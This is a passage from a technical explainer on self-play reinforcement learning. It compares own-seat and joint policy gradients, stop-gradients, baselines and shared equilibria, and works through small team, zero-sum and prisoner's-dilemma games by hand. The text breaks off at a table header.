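# Stop-gradient and joint gradients in self-play training

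## Seats, returns and policy gradients

Self-play trains a program at a game by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced play beyond human level. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models.

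In *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays both sides of two-player text games that involve placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards or bargaining over goods. At the end, the game engine gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw. These two results then have to be turned into a change in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its play. One option is to apply each player's result only to that player's moves, so that if the first player wins, the first player's moves become more likely and the second player's less likely. Another is to apply both results to every move, since one network made them all. But the two results always sum to zero, so the network would learn nothing from any game. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the first option.

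In games whose players can gain or lose together, the players' results do not cancel, so a programmer can either credit each player's moves with that player's own result or credit all moves with everyone's results. Both procedures use one network and add up contributions from all the players, so they are easy to confuse. What does each procedure optimize, and when are the two equivalent?

### Games and their seats

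A seat is one player's position in a game, such as White in chess, regardless of which program or person fills it. At each step, every seat whose turn it is receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment, which represents the game's rules and chance events, then moves to a new state and gives every seat a reward, often zero until the end. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given an observation. A seat's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Some methods shrink later rewards slightly using a discount factor.

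A single network can play two seats differently, provided its input includes the seat. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on language models in social games, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of the model's input) specifies which player the model is. *SPIRAL* (2025), the method that Li and colleagues extend, gives the two players the same parameters by setting θ₀ = θ₁ = θ. This sharing causes nearly all the difficulty, because any change to the player also changes the opponent.

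Games differ in how the rewards of their seats relate. In a team game all seats receive the same reward, as when two people carry a wardrobe downstairs and succeed or fail together. In a zero-sum game the returns always add up to zero, as when friends play poker for money and one player's winnings are the others' losses. Mixed-motive games lie between these, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a manufacturer and its supplier both gain when the product sells, but they haggle over the price of the parts. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) lists supply chains and joint ventures among such cases, and treats the balance between cooperation and competition as a matter of degree, with team games at one end and zero-sum games at the other.

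Constant-sum games belong with zero-sum games. In a chess match with one point for the winner and none for the loser, the points add up to one, but subtracting half a point from each side makes the match zero-sum without changing any incentives. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of test games for models that handle images and text, defines a mixed-motive game as one whose rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. Taken literally, that definition would include the chess match.

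A Nash equilibrium is a choice of policies, one for each seat, such that no seat could raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. Each policy is then a best response to the others.

This definition doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve two years each if both lie to the police and seven years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both confess and serve seven years.

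### The policy gradient for one player

Leave the second player out for a moment. One policy with parameters θ acts in an environment, and its expected return J(θ) is the average of the return R over all possible episodes τ, each weighted by its probability p(τ; θ). Training should move θ in the direction in which J rises fastest. That direction is the gradient ∇J, the list of J's slopes with respect to each parameter. The difficulty is that the environment may be a black box, and a result of "win" or "lose" has no slope to speak of. The way round it is a piece of school calculus: the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∇p equals p ∇log p. Therefore

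∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ; θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ],

where the sums run over episodes and E stands for the average over episodes that the current policy plays.

The probability of an episode is a product: the chance of the starting position, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each new state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The next step takes a single line in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization: the environment does not depend on θ, so its terms have gradient zero and drop out. What remains is

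∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) ],

with π for the policy, aₜ for the action at step t and oₜ for the observation before it. Each ∇log π is the score of an action, the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make that action more likely.

The REINFORCE algorithm plays a batch of episodes with the current policy, multiplies the score of every action by the return of its episode, averages over the batch, and moves θ a small step along the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits it to Williams (1992) and describes it as imitation of one's own past actions, weighted by how well they turned out. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, point out that it needs only sampled values of the return, not the return's derivative, so it works with discrete moves and discontinuous rewards. Its estimates are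 noisy, however, and a method that differentiates the return directly, where one is available, tends to give estimates that vary less.

A card player with a single parameter θ illustrates the recipe. The player raises with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise folds. The score is 1 − p for raising and −p for folding. If raising returns 1 and folding returns 0, the expected return is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The recipe gives (1 − p) × 1 with probability p and −p × 0 otherwise, which averages to the same p(1 − p). At p = ½, the true slope is ¼, and each episode produces an update of ½ or 0 with equal probability.

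### Baselines

Most implementations multiply the score by R − b instead of R, where b is a baseline, a reference value such as the average return so far. The difference R − b is the advantage. Subtracting b changes the average update by −E[b × score]. If b does not depend on the action, it comes out in front of the average over actions and leaves −b × E[score], and the average score is zero:

Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

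Action probabilities must add up to one, so any push towards one action is a push away from others, and on average these pushes cancel out.

If the card player's baseline is ½, raising yields ½ × ½ = ¼ and folding yields −½ × −½ = ¼, so every episode produces exactly the right update. A baseline of 10 yields −4½ for raising and +5 for folding. The average is still ¼, but estimating it accurately would take a very large batch.

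In self-play a good baseline has to differ by seat because, as Li and colleagues note, most games favour whoever moves first. A shared baseline that does not depend on the current actions makes the update noisier but leaves its average unchanged, so *Breaking the Impasse* goes too far in claiming that one baseline for both roles leads to biased gradients. Bias arises only when the baseline includes the action's own result, and even then it can be harmless. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) works out a common case, in which the baseline is the mean return of a group of G samples that includes the sample being evaluated. This multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, which is four fifths for a group of five, and does not change its direction.

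Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that the baseline for a random choice may depend on anything the choice does not influence. In a game of simultaneous moves, the baseline for one seat's action can therefore include the opponent's simultaneous action, but not the opponent's reply.

### What a stop-gradient does

Software for neural networks computes derivatives automatically, and a stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant even though it depends on the parameters. For example, if f(x, y) = xy and y = x, the function is x², which has the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3. With a stop-gradient on y, the value is still 9, but the slope is 3 because only the first factor is treated as variable. The reference manual of JAX, a library for numerical computing, says the operation returns its argument unchanged and blocks derivatives from passing through.

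A stop-gradient can reverse the direction in which a parameter moves. In *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, Mikulik and Hessel work through TD(0), a standard rule for learning to predict returns. TD(0) moves each prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the next prediction, and both predictions depend on the same parameters. In their example with three parameters, the full derivative of the squared error is (2.4, −2.4, 2.4). With a stop-gradient on the target it is (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4), so the first parameter moves the opposite way. They add that the TD(0) update is not the gradient of any loss function. An update with a stop-gradient can therefore be usable without following the gradient of any objective, and the formula without the stop-gradient does not show what the update optimizes.

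In self-play, x is the parameters in the learning seat and y is the parameters in the other seat, and the two have the same values. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the value of a policy against a competitor in this form, as J(θ; μ). It takes the gradient with respect to θ alone, using the current policy as the competitor μ.

### The opponent's missing scores

The word "stop" is a little misleading when an update uses scores, because the opponent's moves reach the learner as sampled actions, plain data such as "bishop takes knight", and no derivative runs through them anyway. The opponent's dependence on θ enters at the step of the derivation where the environment dropped out. With two players, the probability of an episode also includes the probability of the opponent's actions. That factor remains in the derivation if the same network chooses the actions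 for both players, but if the opponent's network has its own parameters, the factor doesn't depend on θ and drops out along with the dice and the rules.

Write S₀ for the sum of the scores of seat 0's actions in an episode, S₁ for the same sum in seat 1, and R₀ for seat 0's return. When θ changes in both seats at once, the derivative of seat 0's expected return is

E[ R₀ (S₀ + S₁) ].

This is a special case of a theorem by Schulman and colleagues, in which the gradient includes the score of every random choice that depends on the parameters and influences the result. Stopping the gradient at the opponent means using E[ R₀ S₀ ] instead. The programmer can do this by leaving S₁ out of the sum, without calling a stop-gradient function. Li and colleagues describe their opponent as "a copy of the current policy through which no gradient is taken", and their formula accordingly multiplies each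 seat's return only by the scores of that seat's own actions.

Many papers likewise treat the opponent's moves as part of the environment. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*. They make a similar assumption about the look-ahead search that guides their training, but note that if the search uses the parameters being trained, its results depend on those parameters and the gradient is only an approximation. Freezing the search's parameters would fix this, but they expect it would slow learning.

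### Three meanings of "frozen"

Descriptions of self-play often call the opponent "frozen" or "fixed", and the words cover three different arrangements.

The most literal way to hold an opponent fixed is to use a snapshot, a stored earlier version of the policy that no longer learns. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots to box, fence and play air hockey against snapshots. They add the current policy to a pool every 2,000 updates. Every 200 updates, each of ten groups of parallel games draws a new opponent from the pool, choosing the newest with a probability of 0.6 to 0.8. They also show that one can average over a fixed opponent's actions and fold them into the environment's transitions and rewards, which leaves a one-player problem. The derivation for one player then holds exactly until the next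 draw changes the problem.

A live copy is the current policy playing the other seat. It changes with every update, and is "frozen" only in the sense that the learner's return isn't used to credit its actions. *GameSmith* uses this kind of opponent. One training run can mix live copies with snapshots. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes one setting for the number of steps between saving opponents, and another for how often the learner plays against its current self instead of a saved opponent.

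The opponent can also have a separate network. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) trains two sets of parameters, x and y, and treats y as a fixed opponent while it estimates the gradient for x, then does the reverse. Both networks keep learning, so the opponent keeps changing, as a live copy does, but a small change to x does not change y. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) makes the same distinction between its main method, which has a policy model for each player, and a self-play version with one model for both.

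The opponent's scores therefore don't belong in the learner's gradient when the opponent is a snapshot or a separate network. Omitting them is a choice when the opponent is a live copy, because the next step in θ also changes the opponent, and E[ R₀ S₀ ] leaves out the effect of that change on seat 0's return.

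## Own-seat and joint gradients: which returns are credited to which actions

E[ R₀ S₀ ] leaves out the term E[ R₀ S₁ ], which credits the second seat's actions with the first seat's return. The second seat's return can also multiply either seat's score, so a two-player game has four products of a return and a score. Self-play updates differ in which of these products they sum.

### From separate copies to one network

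Suppose first that each seat has its own copy of the network. Seat 0 plays with parameters θ₀, seat 1 plays with θ₁, and their expected returns are J₀(θ₀, θ₁) and J₁(θ₀, θ₁). Each return depends on both copies because both seats' actions affect the outcome.

As in the derivation for one player, differentiating with respect to one copy's parameters leaves only the scores of the actions that this copy chose:

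∂J₀/∂θ₀ = E[ R₀ S₀ ] and ∂J₀/∂θ₁ = E[ R₀ S₁ ].

The same argument gives E[ R₁ S₀ ] and E[ R₁ S₁ ] for J₁. The comparison method in *Competitive Policy Optimization* uses only ∂J₀/∂θ₀ and ∂J₁/∂θ₁, so each player improves its own return as if the other player stayed constant.

Now set θ₀ = θ₁ = θ. As with the function xy when y = x, where each factor supplied half of the slope, the contributions of the two copies add up, and seat 0's expected return has the gradient E[ R₀ S₀ ] + E[ R₀ S₁ ]. Adding the corresponding terms for seat 1 gives the joint gradient, the derivative of the summed return:

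∇(J₀ + J₁) = E[ R₀ S₀ ] + E[ R₀ S₁ ] + E[ R₁ S₀ ] + E[ R₁ S₁ ].

With n seats, the sum has n² terms, one E[ Rᵢ Sⱼ ] for every pair of a return i and a score j. For two seats, the terms form this table:

| | Scores of seat 0's actions | Scores of seat 1's actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Return of seat 0** | E[ R₀ S₀ ] (own-seat) | E[ R₀ S₁ ] (cross term) |
| **Return of seat 1** | E[ R₁ S₀ ] (cross term) | E[ R₁ S₁ ] (own-seat) |

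The own-seat gradient is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry measures what a seat would gain if its own copy changed and the other copy stayed the same. A cross term measures what a seat would gain if the other copy changed. For example, if seat 0 is a manufacturer and seat 1 is its supplier, E[ R₀ S₁ ] points towards better parts at lower prices, whether or not the supplier can afford to supply them.

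"Summing the gradients over all seats" could mean either the own-seat gradient or the joint gradient. With ten seats, the own-seat gradient omits 90 of the table's 100 entries, the ones that link one seat's actions to another seat's return.

The entries in a column share the same score, so the whole table adds up to E[ (R₀ + R₁)(S₀ + S₁) ]. This is also the own-seat gradient of a different game in which every seat receives the total of all returns. A programmer can therefore obtain the joint gradient by changing the rewards, without changing the training algorithm.

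In a team game, R₀ and R₁ are equal, so the two rows of the table are identical. The diagonal therefore sums to half of the table's total, or 1/n of it with n seats. The own-seat and joint gradients point the same way, and a larger step size for the own-seat gradient makes up for its shorter length. This is the case where summing own-seat gradients does optimize the joint outcome.

In a zero-sum game the bottom row is the negative of the top row, so the joint gradient is zero, as in the games of Li and colleagues, while the own-seat gradient is E[ R₀ (S₀ − S₁) ]. In chess with one point for a win, the total is always 1, so each episode contributes S₀ + S₁ to the joint gradient. The joint gradient is also zero in expectation, because the scores S₀ and S₁ have mean zero, but its estimate from a finite batch would move the parameters at random.

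Mixed-motive games have no such general rule. The two gradients can even point in opposite directions, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The two updates in code

In the following pseudocode, R[j] is the return of seat j in the current episode and S[j] is the sum of the scores of its actions. This version computes the own-seat gradient:

```
g = 0
for each episode in the batch:
    play the episode with policy θ in every seat
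    for each seat j:
        credit = R[j]
        g = g + credit × S[j]
θ = θ + step_size × g / number_of_episodes
```

For the joint gradient, one line changes:

```
        credit = R[0] + R[1] + ... + R[n-1]
```

The two versions use the same network and the same loop over seats, and differ only in which returns they credit to each action. If an action loses its own seat one point and gains another seat five, the own-seat version makes that action less likely, while the joint version makes it more likely. A baseline must estimate each seat's own return in the own-seat version and the total return across seats in the joint version.

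### A randomly chosen seat

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, worked out what the own-seat version optimizes when several players share a network. Their example is a simulated market in which merchants buy and sell a good. One network sets the prices for all merchants, none of whom can see the others' prices. The network's input includes a merchant's "type", which covers the customers it can reach and how willing it is to hold a large stock. Training pools all the merchants' experience but treats each merchant's observations, actions and rewards as a separate sequence.

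Their analysis rests on a function V̂(π₁, π₂), the expected return of a merchant drawn at random who plays policy π₁ while all the others play π₂. Proposition 1 states that, given unlimited episodes, the pooled update equals the gradient of V̂ with respect to the parameters of π₁ alone, evaluated where both policies are the current one:

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ Rᵢ Sᵢ ] = ∇_θ₁ V̂(π_θ₁, π_θ₂) at θ₁ = θ₂ = θ.

The proof takes two steps. Merchant i's contribution, E[ Rᵢ Sᵢ ], is the derivative of that merchant's expected return when only its own copy of the policy changes. The average of these derivatives is the derivative of the average return, V̂.

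On average, each update therefore starts with every merchant on the current policy, picks one at random, and improves that merchant's return while the others' policies stay fixed. Using all the merchants instead of one makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change the average update, so pooling the experience of ten merchants doesn't make the update more cooperative.

*Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) arrives at the same kind of gradient for games with infinitely many players. The usual method differentiates with respect to one player's parameters alone, which is impossible when all players share them. The paper therefore introduces a second variable, r. One player at a time follows r while the others follow the current strategy s. The method averages the players' payoffs and differentiates with respect to r, holding s constant so that no cross terms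 appear. Only then does it set r equal to s.

### Shared equilibrium

If own-seat training settles down, where does it settle? Vadori and colleagues compare it to a contest in which two people each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays White. Each program has to do well with both colours. A policy π* is a shared equilibrium if nobody could do better against it by submitting something else:

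V̂(π, π*) ≤ V̂(π*, π*) for every policy π.

In an ε-shared equilibrium, another submission could gain at most ε.

This Nash equilibrium of the contest is also a Nash equilibrium of the game itself if the input identifies the seat and the network can represent any policy. A rival program could copy π* everywhere except in the black seat, so π* must already play Black as well as possible against its own White, and vice versa. A network that receives no seat label, or is too small to play every seat well, has to compromise between seats. The result may be an equilibrium of the contest but not of the game, because a specialist could do better in one seat even if no rival network does better on average over the seats.

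A shared equilibrium need not exist among the policies that a network can represent, and self-play need not find one that does exist. Vadori and colleagues prove that self-play gets there under a condition they call extended transitivity. It requires a bounded function T, which assigns a number to each policy, such that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 for which

V̂(y, x) − V̂(x, x) > ε implies T(y) − T(x) > δ, for all policies x and y.

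T measures skill. Whenever switching from x to y increases a player's return against opponents who still play x, T(y) must exceed T(x) by at least some fixed margin. Elo ratings in chess rely on a similar assumption, since they predict results from the difference between two players' ratings.

The proof uses this condition to show that a repeated process must end. Everyone starts on x₀. If some policy x₁ gains more than ε against x₀, everyone moves to x₁, and the step repeats from there. Each round raises T by more than δ, and T is bounded, so the process must end. If T lies between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.01, it ends in fewer than 100 rounds. At that point no policy gains more than ε against the current one, so the current policy is an ε-shared equilibrium.

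The theorem is of limited help in actual gradient training because it requires every update to gain more than ε against the previous policy. Training usually takes many small steps, whose individual gains may fall below ε long before training ends. Vadori and colleagues also apply the result to the endpoint of any sequence of such gradient updates, but the proof they rely on uses a sequence to which no further policy could be added. A gradient method can stop earlier, at a policy that no small change improves but that a very different policy would beat.

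### How demanding the condition is

Rock-paper-scissors violates extended transitivity. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so T would have to rise at every step of a cycle, which is impossible. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess. In games with hidden information or mixed motives, such as poker or negotiation, it can cycle and leave a policy that opponents easily exploit.

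But extended transitivity is too strict even for chess, because it has to hold for all policies, including bad ones. Three weak chess programs, where each reliably beats the next in a circle, are enough to rule out any T, even if training never produces policies like them.

The condition can also fail in a team game. Suppose two workers receive a shared bonus if they choose different jobs, and one network chooses for both. If both take job A, either worker can earn the bonus for both by switching to B while the other stays. If both take job B, the same is true of switching to A. T would have to be higher for B than for A and also higher for A than for B. Even so, the own-seat gradient is half of the joint gradient, so small enough steps along it raise the expected bonus until it levels off.

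The job example also shows that extended transitivity differs from the better-known condition of being an exact potential game. In an exact potential game, whenever one player changes policy, the change in a single function equals that player's gain. Team games are the simplest case, with the shared reward as that function. Vadori and colleagues note that their condition is looser in that it only concerns changes that start with everyone on the same policy. However, moving everyone to a new policy also requires the second player to switch. In their decomposition for potential games, the change in T is the first player's gain plus the second player's gain or loss. In the job example, the first worker's switch earns the bonus and the second worker's switch loses it.

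Even when the condition holds, the players may not end up better off. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies it if T is the probability of confessing, but a rise in this "skill" leaves both prisoners worse off.

### What the market experiments test

Most of Vadori and colleagues' experiments concern calibration, which means adjusting the merchants' types until the simulated market matches given targets, such as one merchant's market share. A second learner adjusts the types while the merchants go on learning. In five experiments with 5 to 10 merchants and 500 customers, this method came closer to the targets than Bayesian optimization, a standard way of choosing which settings to try next, and got there more smoothly.

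They did not compare own-seat with joint gradients, and they used convergence of the merchants' rewards to judge whether the merchants had reached an equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because rewards can converge even when a merchant could easily do better. Under Bayesian optimization, for example, one merchant's reward converged to a negative value, although a merchant can always earn zero by doing nothing. They attribute this to abrupt changes in the merchants' types, which left the shared policy too little time to adapt.

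In a follow-up, *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to currency trading between dealers and their clients. They prove a convergence rate for shared-policy training when the clients do not learn, again assuming a form of transitivity. They relate this assumption to potential games, where some function rises whenever a player benefits from changing its own policy. They also write that no algorithm is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in general games of their kind, with many players, mixed motives and continuous states and actions. For their market, they estimate how much of the game resembles a potential game and how much tends to produce cycles.

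### One return through both seats' scores

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a single row of the table instead of the diagonal or the full table. It trains agents for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mainly against an opponent that approximates the best response to the agent. To encourage cooperation, it adds a self-play step in which the current policy plays both seats. The update for this step multiplies the first seat's return by the scores of both seats' actions. In the pseudocode, the credit line becomes `credit = R[0]` for every seat.

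On average, this step follows

E[ R₀ (S₀ + S₁) ] = ∇J₀(θ, θ),

which is the exact gradient of the first seat's return in self-play. The second seat's return doesn't appear, so it is surprising that the step should encourage cooperation. Proposition D.2 of the paper explains it: in a symmetric game, this gradient is proportional to the gradient for self-play with shared rewards, in which both seats receive R₀ + R₁.

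"Symmetric" here means that if the two players swap situations and actions, they also swap rewards, and the environment's probabilities for the next state stay the same. Every starting position must also be as likely as its mirror image, and both seats must apply the same policy to their own view of the game. For chess, *Reinforcement Learning* describes a function that rearranges the input board so that each player sees its own pieces in the same place.

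Under these assumptions, every episode is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which the two returns have changed places. The seats therefore have the same expected return under any shared policy, so J₀(θ, θ) = J₁(θ, θ) for every θ. Functions that are equal everywhere have equal gradients, which means that the two rows of the table have the same sum. One row is then half of the table:

E[ R₀ (S₀ + S₁) ] = ½ E[ (R₀ + R₁)(S₀ + S₁) ].

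Vadori et al. and Aghajohari et al. both describe their updates as self-play, and both analyse symmetric games, although Vadori et al. create the symmetry by drawing a seat at random. The first update credits each player's actions with only that player's return, while the second in effect credits every player's actions with all players' returns. This difference comes from how the gradient is taken, not from the symmetry. Vadori et al. differentiate V̂(π₁, π₂) with respect to π₁ alone, whereas Aghajohari et al. let both policies change. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first update leads to confession and the second to silence.

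### Without the symmetry

When one network plays both a seller in seat 0 and a buyer in seat 1, crediting both seats with the seller's return makes the seller more likely to demand high prices and the buyer more likely to pay them, so the buyer learns to overpay. The network does get better at maximizing J₀(θ, θ), but half of that improvement may come from playing the buyer's seat worse.

In a zero-sum game, the damage is easy to state exactly. Since R₀ = −R₁, the term that trains the second seat is

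E[ R₀ S₁ ] = −E[ R₁ S₁ ],

the reverse of the second seat's own-seat gradient. If a network always plays White in seat 0 and Black in seat 1, crediting every move with White's result makes Black's blunders more likely whenever White wins. The second seat learns to lose for the benefit of the first. White's results improve, while White's play may not, since it faces a worse and worse opponent.

One remedy is to add the second seat's return, which restores the full table. Another is to assign the roles by a coin toss before each episode, which makes the game symmetric. With either remedy, the update optimizes the combined return of the buyer and the seller.

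Neither remedy helps in chess. With random colours, the game is symmetric and zero-sum, so whatever the policy gains in one seat it loses in the other. Corollary D.3 of Aghajohari and colleagues shows that the gradient of one seat's return through both seats' scores is then zero. A single episode still produces a nonzero update, because R₀ (S₀ + S₁) is zero only on average, so the training updates would be pure noise.

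The cancellation can also be exact. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) studies a setup where a language model writes out a strategy and the training program scores the same text in both roles of a zero-sum game. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group. If both roles belong to one group, their rewards push the text's probability in opposite directions by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the game's rewards. The paper's proof does not cover separate copies of the policy or different comparison groups for the two roles.

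### More than one self-play update

Some updates do not correspond to any selection from the table. *Competitive Policy Optimization* presents a method for zero-sum games whose self-play version first moves the shared parameters in the direction that benefits player 1, then moves them from there in the direction that benefits player 2. A footnote mentions the alternative of updating two copies of the parameters separately and averaging them.

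Both recipes move in the same direction. The algorithm estimates all the derivatives before it moves anything, so the two-step version adds both moves together, and averaging the two copies gives half that sum. If each move contained only that player's own gradient, both recipes would use only the diagonal entries of the table.

The moves also use terms that multiply the return by both players' scores, written E[ R₀ S₀ S₁ᵀ ] in the notation used here. This matrix describes how a change in one player's parameters would alter the other player's gradient. Each player can then take the other's likely move into account while still pursuing its own return. A cross term such as E[ R₀ S₁ ] instead changes seat 1's actions for the benefit of seat 0.

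In a simple soccer game, the self-play version won slightly more games than the version with two networks. The paper suggests this is probably because a single network could exploit the symmetry between the players. With ordinary gradients, however, switching from two networks to self-play brought no clear improvement.

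## Three small games worked by hand

The three games are a team game, a zero-sum game and a mixed-motive game. In each, two players simultaneously choose between two actions. One network chooses for both players, taking the first action with probability p. To keep the players separate while differentiating, we write q for the other player's probability and J(p, q) for the expected return of the player who uses p. We set q = p only after differentiating.

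The slope of J in p is then the own-seat derivative, the slope in q is the cross term, and their sum is the slope of J(p, p). The players are interchangeable, so the other player's return has the same slopes, and summing over both seats doubles them.

A real network adjusts parameters rather than p itself. With the card player's formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), each slope with respect to θ is the slope with respect to p times p(1 − p). That factor is positive, so all the signs below stay the same.

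### A team game: lifting a wardrobe

Two people each decide whether to lift their end of a wardrobe. If both lift, both receive 1, and otherwise both receive 0. With p as the probability of lifting,

J(p, q) = pq.

The reward's slope in p is q, and its slope in q is p. When q = p, each player's own-seat derivative is p, and the two add to 2p. This sum equals the slope of the joint reward, which is p² when both players use p. The joint gradient counts the shared reward once for each seat, so it is 4p, which has the same direction. From p = 0.5, either update raises p until both people always lift.

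The own-seat derivative always has the same sign as the true slope, even though it treats the partner as a constant and the partner is about to change by the same amount. Swapping the two players leaves the shared reward unchanged, so J(p, q) = J(q, p). When both players are at the same p, a small change by either one therefore has the same effect on the reward. The own-seat derivative includes one of these two equal effects and omits the other, so it is half the true slope.

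Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a related result about where such training can end. If no small change to the shared policy raises the team's reward, then no single player can raise it alone, even by switching to a completely different policy. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could raise the reward by switching to some action, and let every player shift a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two change is roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε the single changes dominate, and they raise the reward on average, so a small change to the shared policy would have raised the reward, which contradicts the assumption. The argument needs a policy that can move a little probability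 onto any one action, which a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve cannot do.

### An old snapshot as the partner

One of their examples shows what goes wrong when the partner is not identical. Two self-driving taxis serve a town where one group of people wants to go home and another wants to go to work. Both taxis receive 2 if they split up and 1 if they drive to the same place. With p as the probability of driving to work,

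J(p, q) = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

The own-seat derivative is 1 − 2q. In self-play q = p, so this becomes 1 − 2p, half of the full slope 2 − 4p. Training settles at p = 0.5, where each taxi picks its destination by coin toss and the expected reward is 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because both destinations are equally good when the other taxi is tossing a coin.

If the partner is instead a snapshot from early in training that drives to work with probability 0.2, the learner's derivative is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 whatever its own p, so p rises to 1. The learner then earns 1.8 when paired with the snapshot, but only 1 when paired with a copy of itself, because both taxis drive to work every time. Two copies of the snapshot earned 1.32, so training has made the team worse. The swapping argument fails because the two taxis no longer have the same p, and because the snapshot stays fixed when the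 learner changes.

In the wardrobe game, an old snapshot does less harm. The learner's derivative is the snapshot's own probability of lifting, which is never negative, so p never moves the wrong way. But if the snapshot never lifts, the derivative is zero, and a learner that isn't already lifting won't start.

The gradient can be zero at a bad policy, even with an identical partner. In another version of the taxi game, each group is large enough to need both taxis, so the reward is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, both the own-seat derivative and the full slope are zero, and the coin toss is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the worst shared policy, with an expected reward of 0.5. If p moves slightly away from 0.5, training takes it to 0 or 1, where the reward is 1.

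### A zero-sum game: a quiz for money

Two players answer the same quiz question, each correctly with probability p. If only one of them is right, the other pays that player 1. The expected return is the chance of being the only one right minus the chance of being the only one wrong:

J(p, q) = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

The own-seat derivative is +1 and the cross term is −1, so the joint gradient, their sum, is 0. The own-seat learner therefore improves until it answers every question correctly. A learner that follows the joint gradient stays at its starting accuracy, even if that is only 10%.

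Both learners earn exactly 0 against their own copies throughout, so their self-play returns are identical. The own-seat learner's progress shows up only against other opponents. Against a snapshot from p = 0.5, the finished learner earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per question.

The same cancellation occurs in every zero-sum or constant-sum game, with any number of seats, because the summed return does not depend on θ and so its gradient is zero. It comes from the returns themselves, unlike the cancellation in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, which depends on how GRPO normalizes rewards.

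Competitive self-play therefore has to leave the cross terms out, as Li and colleagues do.

The quiz is an especially easy case because it is transitive. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if the expected result is the difference between two ratings, f(v) − f(w), where v and w are the two players' parameters. In the quiz the rating is p. The own-seat derivative is +1 for every q, so an old snapshot of the opponent would work as well as a live copy.

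That changes if the result levels off as the gap in ratings grows, as in the Elo model of chess. Suppose the learner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the learner's rating minus the opponent's. The slope is 0.25 between equal players, but less than 0.007 when the learner is 5 points ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues give this flattening as a reason to use self-play, which keeps the opponent's strength close to the learner's.

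Leaving out the cross terms allows a nonzero update but doesn't ensure progress. In what Balduzzi and colleagues call the disc game, each player picks a point in a disc, and the player at (v₁, v₂) receives v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ from the player at (w₁, w₂). When both players are at the same point, the own-seat gradient is (v₂, −v₁), which is perpendicular to the line from the centre to that point. Small steps along this gradient move the policy in a circle around the centre. Each new policy beats the previous one, but after a full turn the policy is back where it started.

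### A mixed-motive game: the prisoner's dilemma

Take a prisoner's dilemma scored in points, where staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing counts as defecting. Two cooperators receive 3 each and two defectors receive 1 each. If only one player defects, that player receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. With p as the probability of cooperating,

J(p, q) = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

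The own-seat derivative is −1 − q, which is negative for every q because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The cross term is 4 − p, which is always positive because a player gains when the partner cooperates more. At p = q = 0.5, these slopes are −1.5 and +3.5, which sum to +2.

The same numbers come out of sampled episodes. At p = 0.5, the score with respect to p is 1/p = +2 for cooperating and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for defecting. Each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The table multiplies one player's return by that player's own score, by the partner's score, and by the sum of both:

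| Player | Partner | Player's return | Own-seat update | Cross term | Sum |
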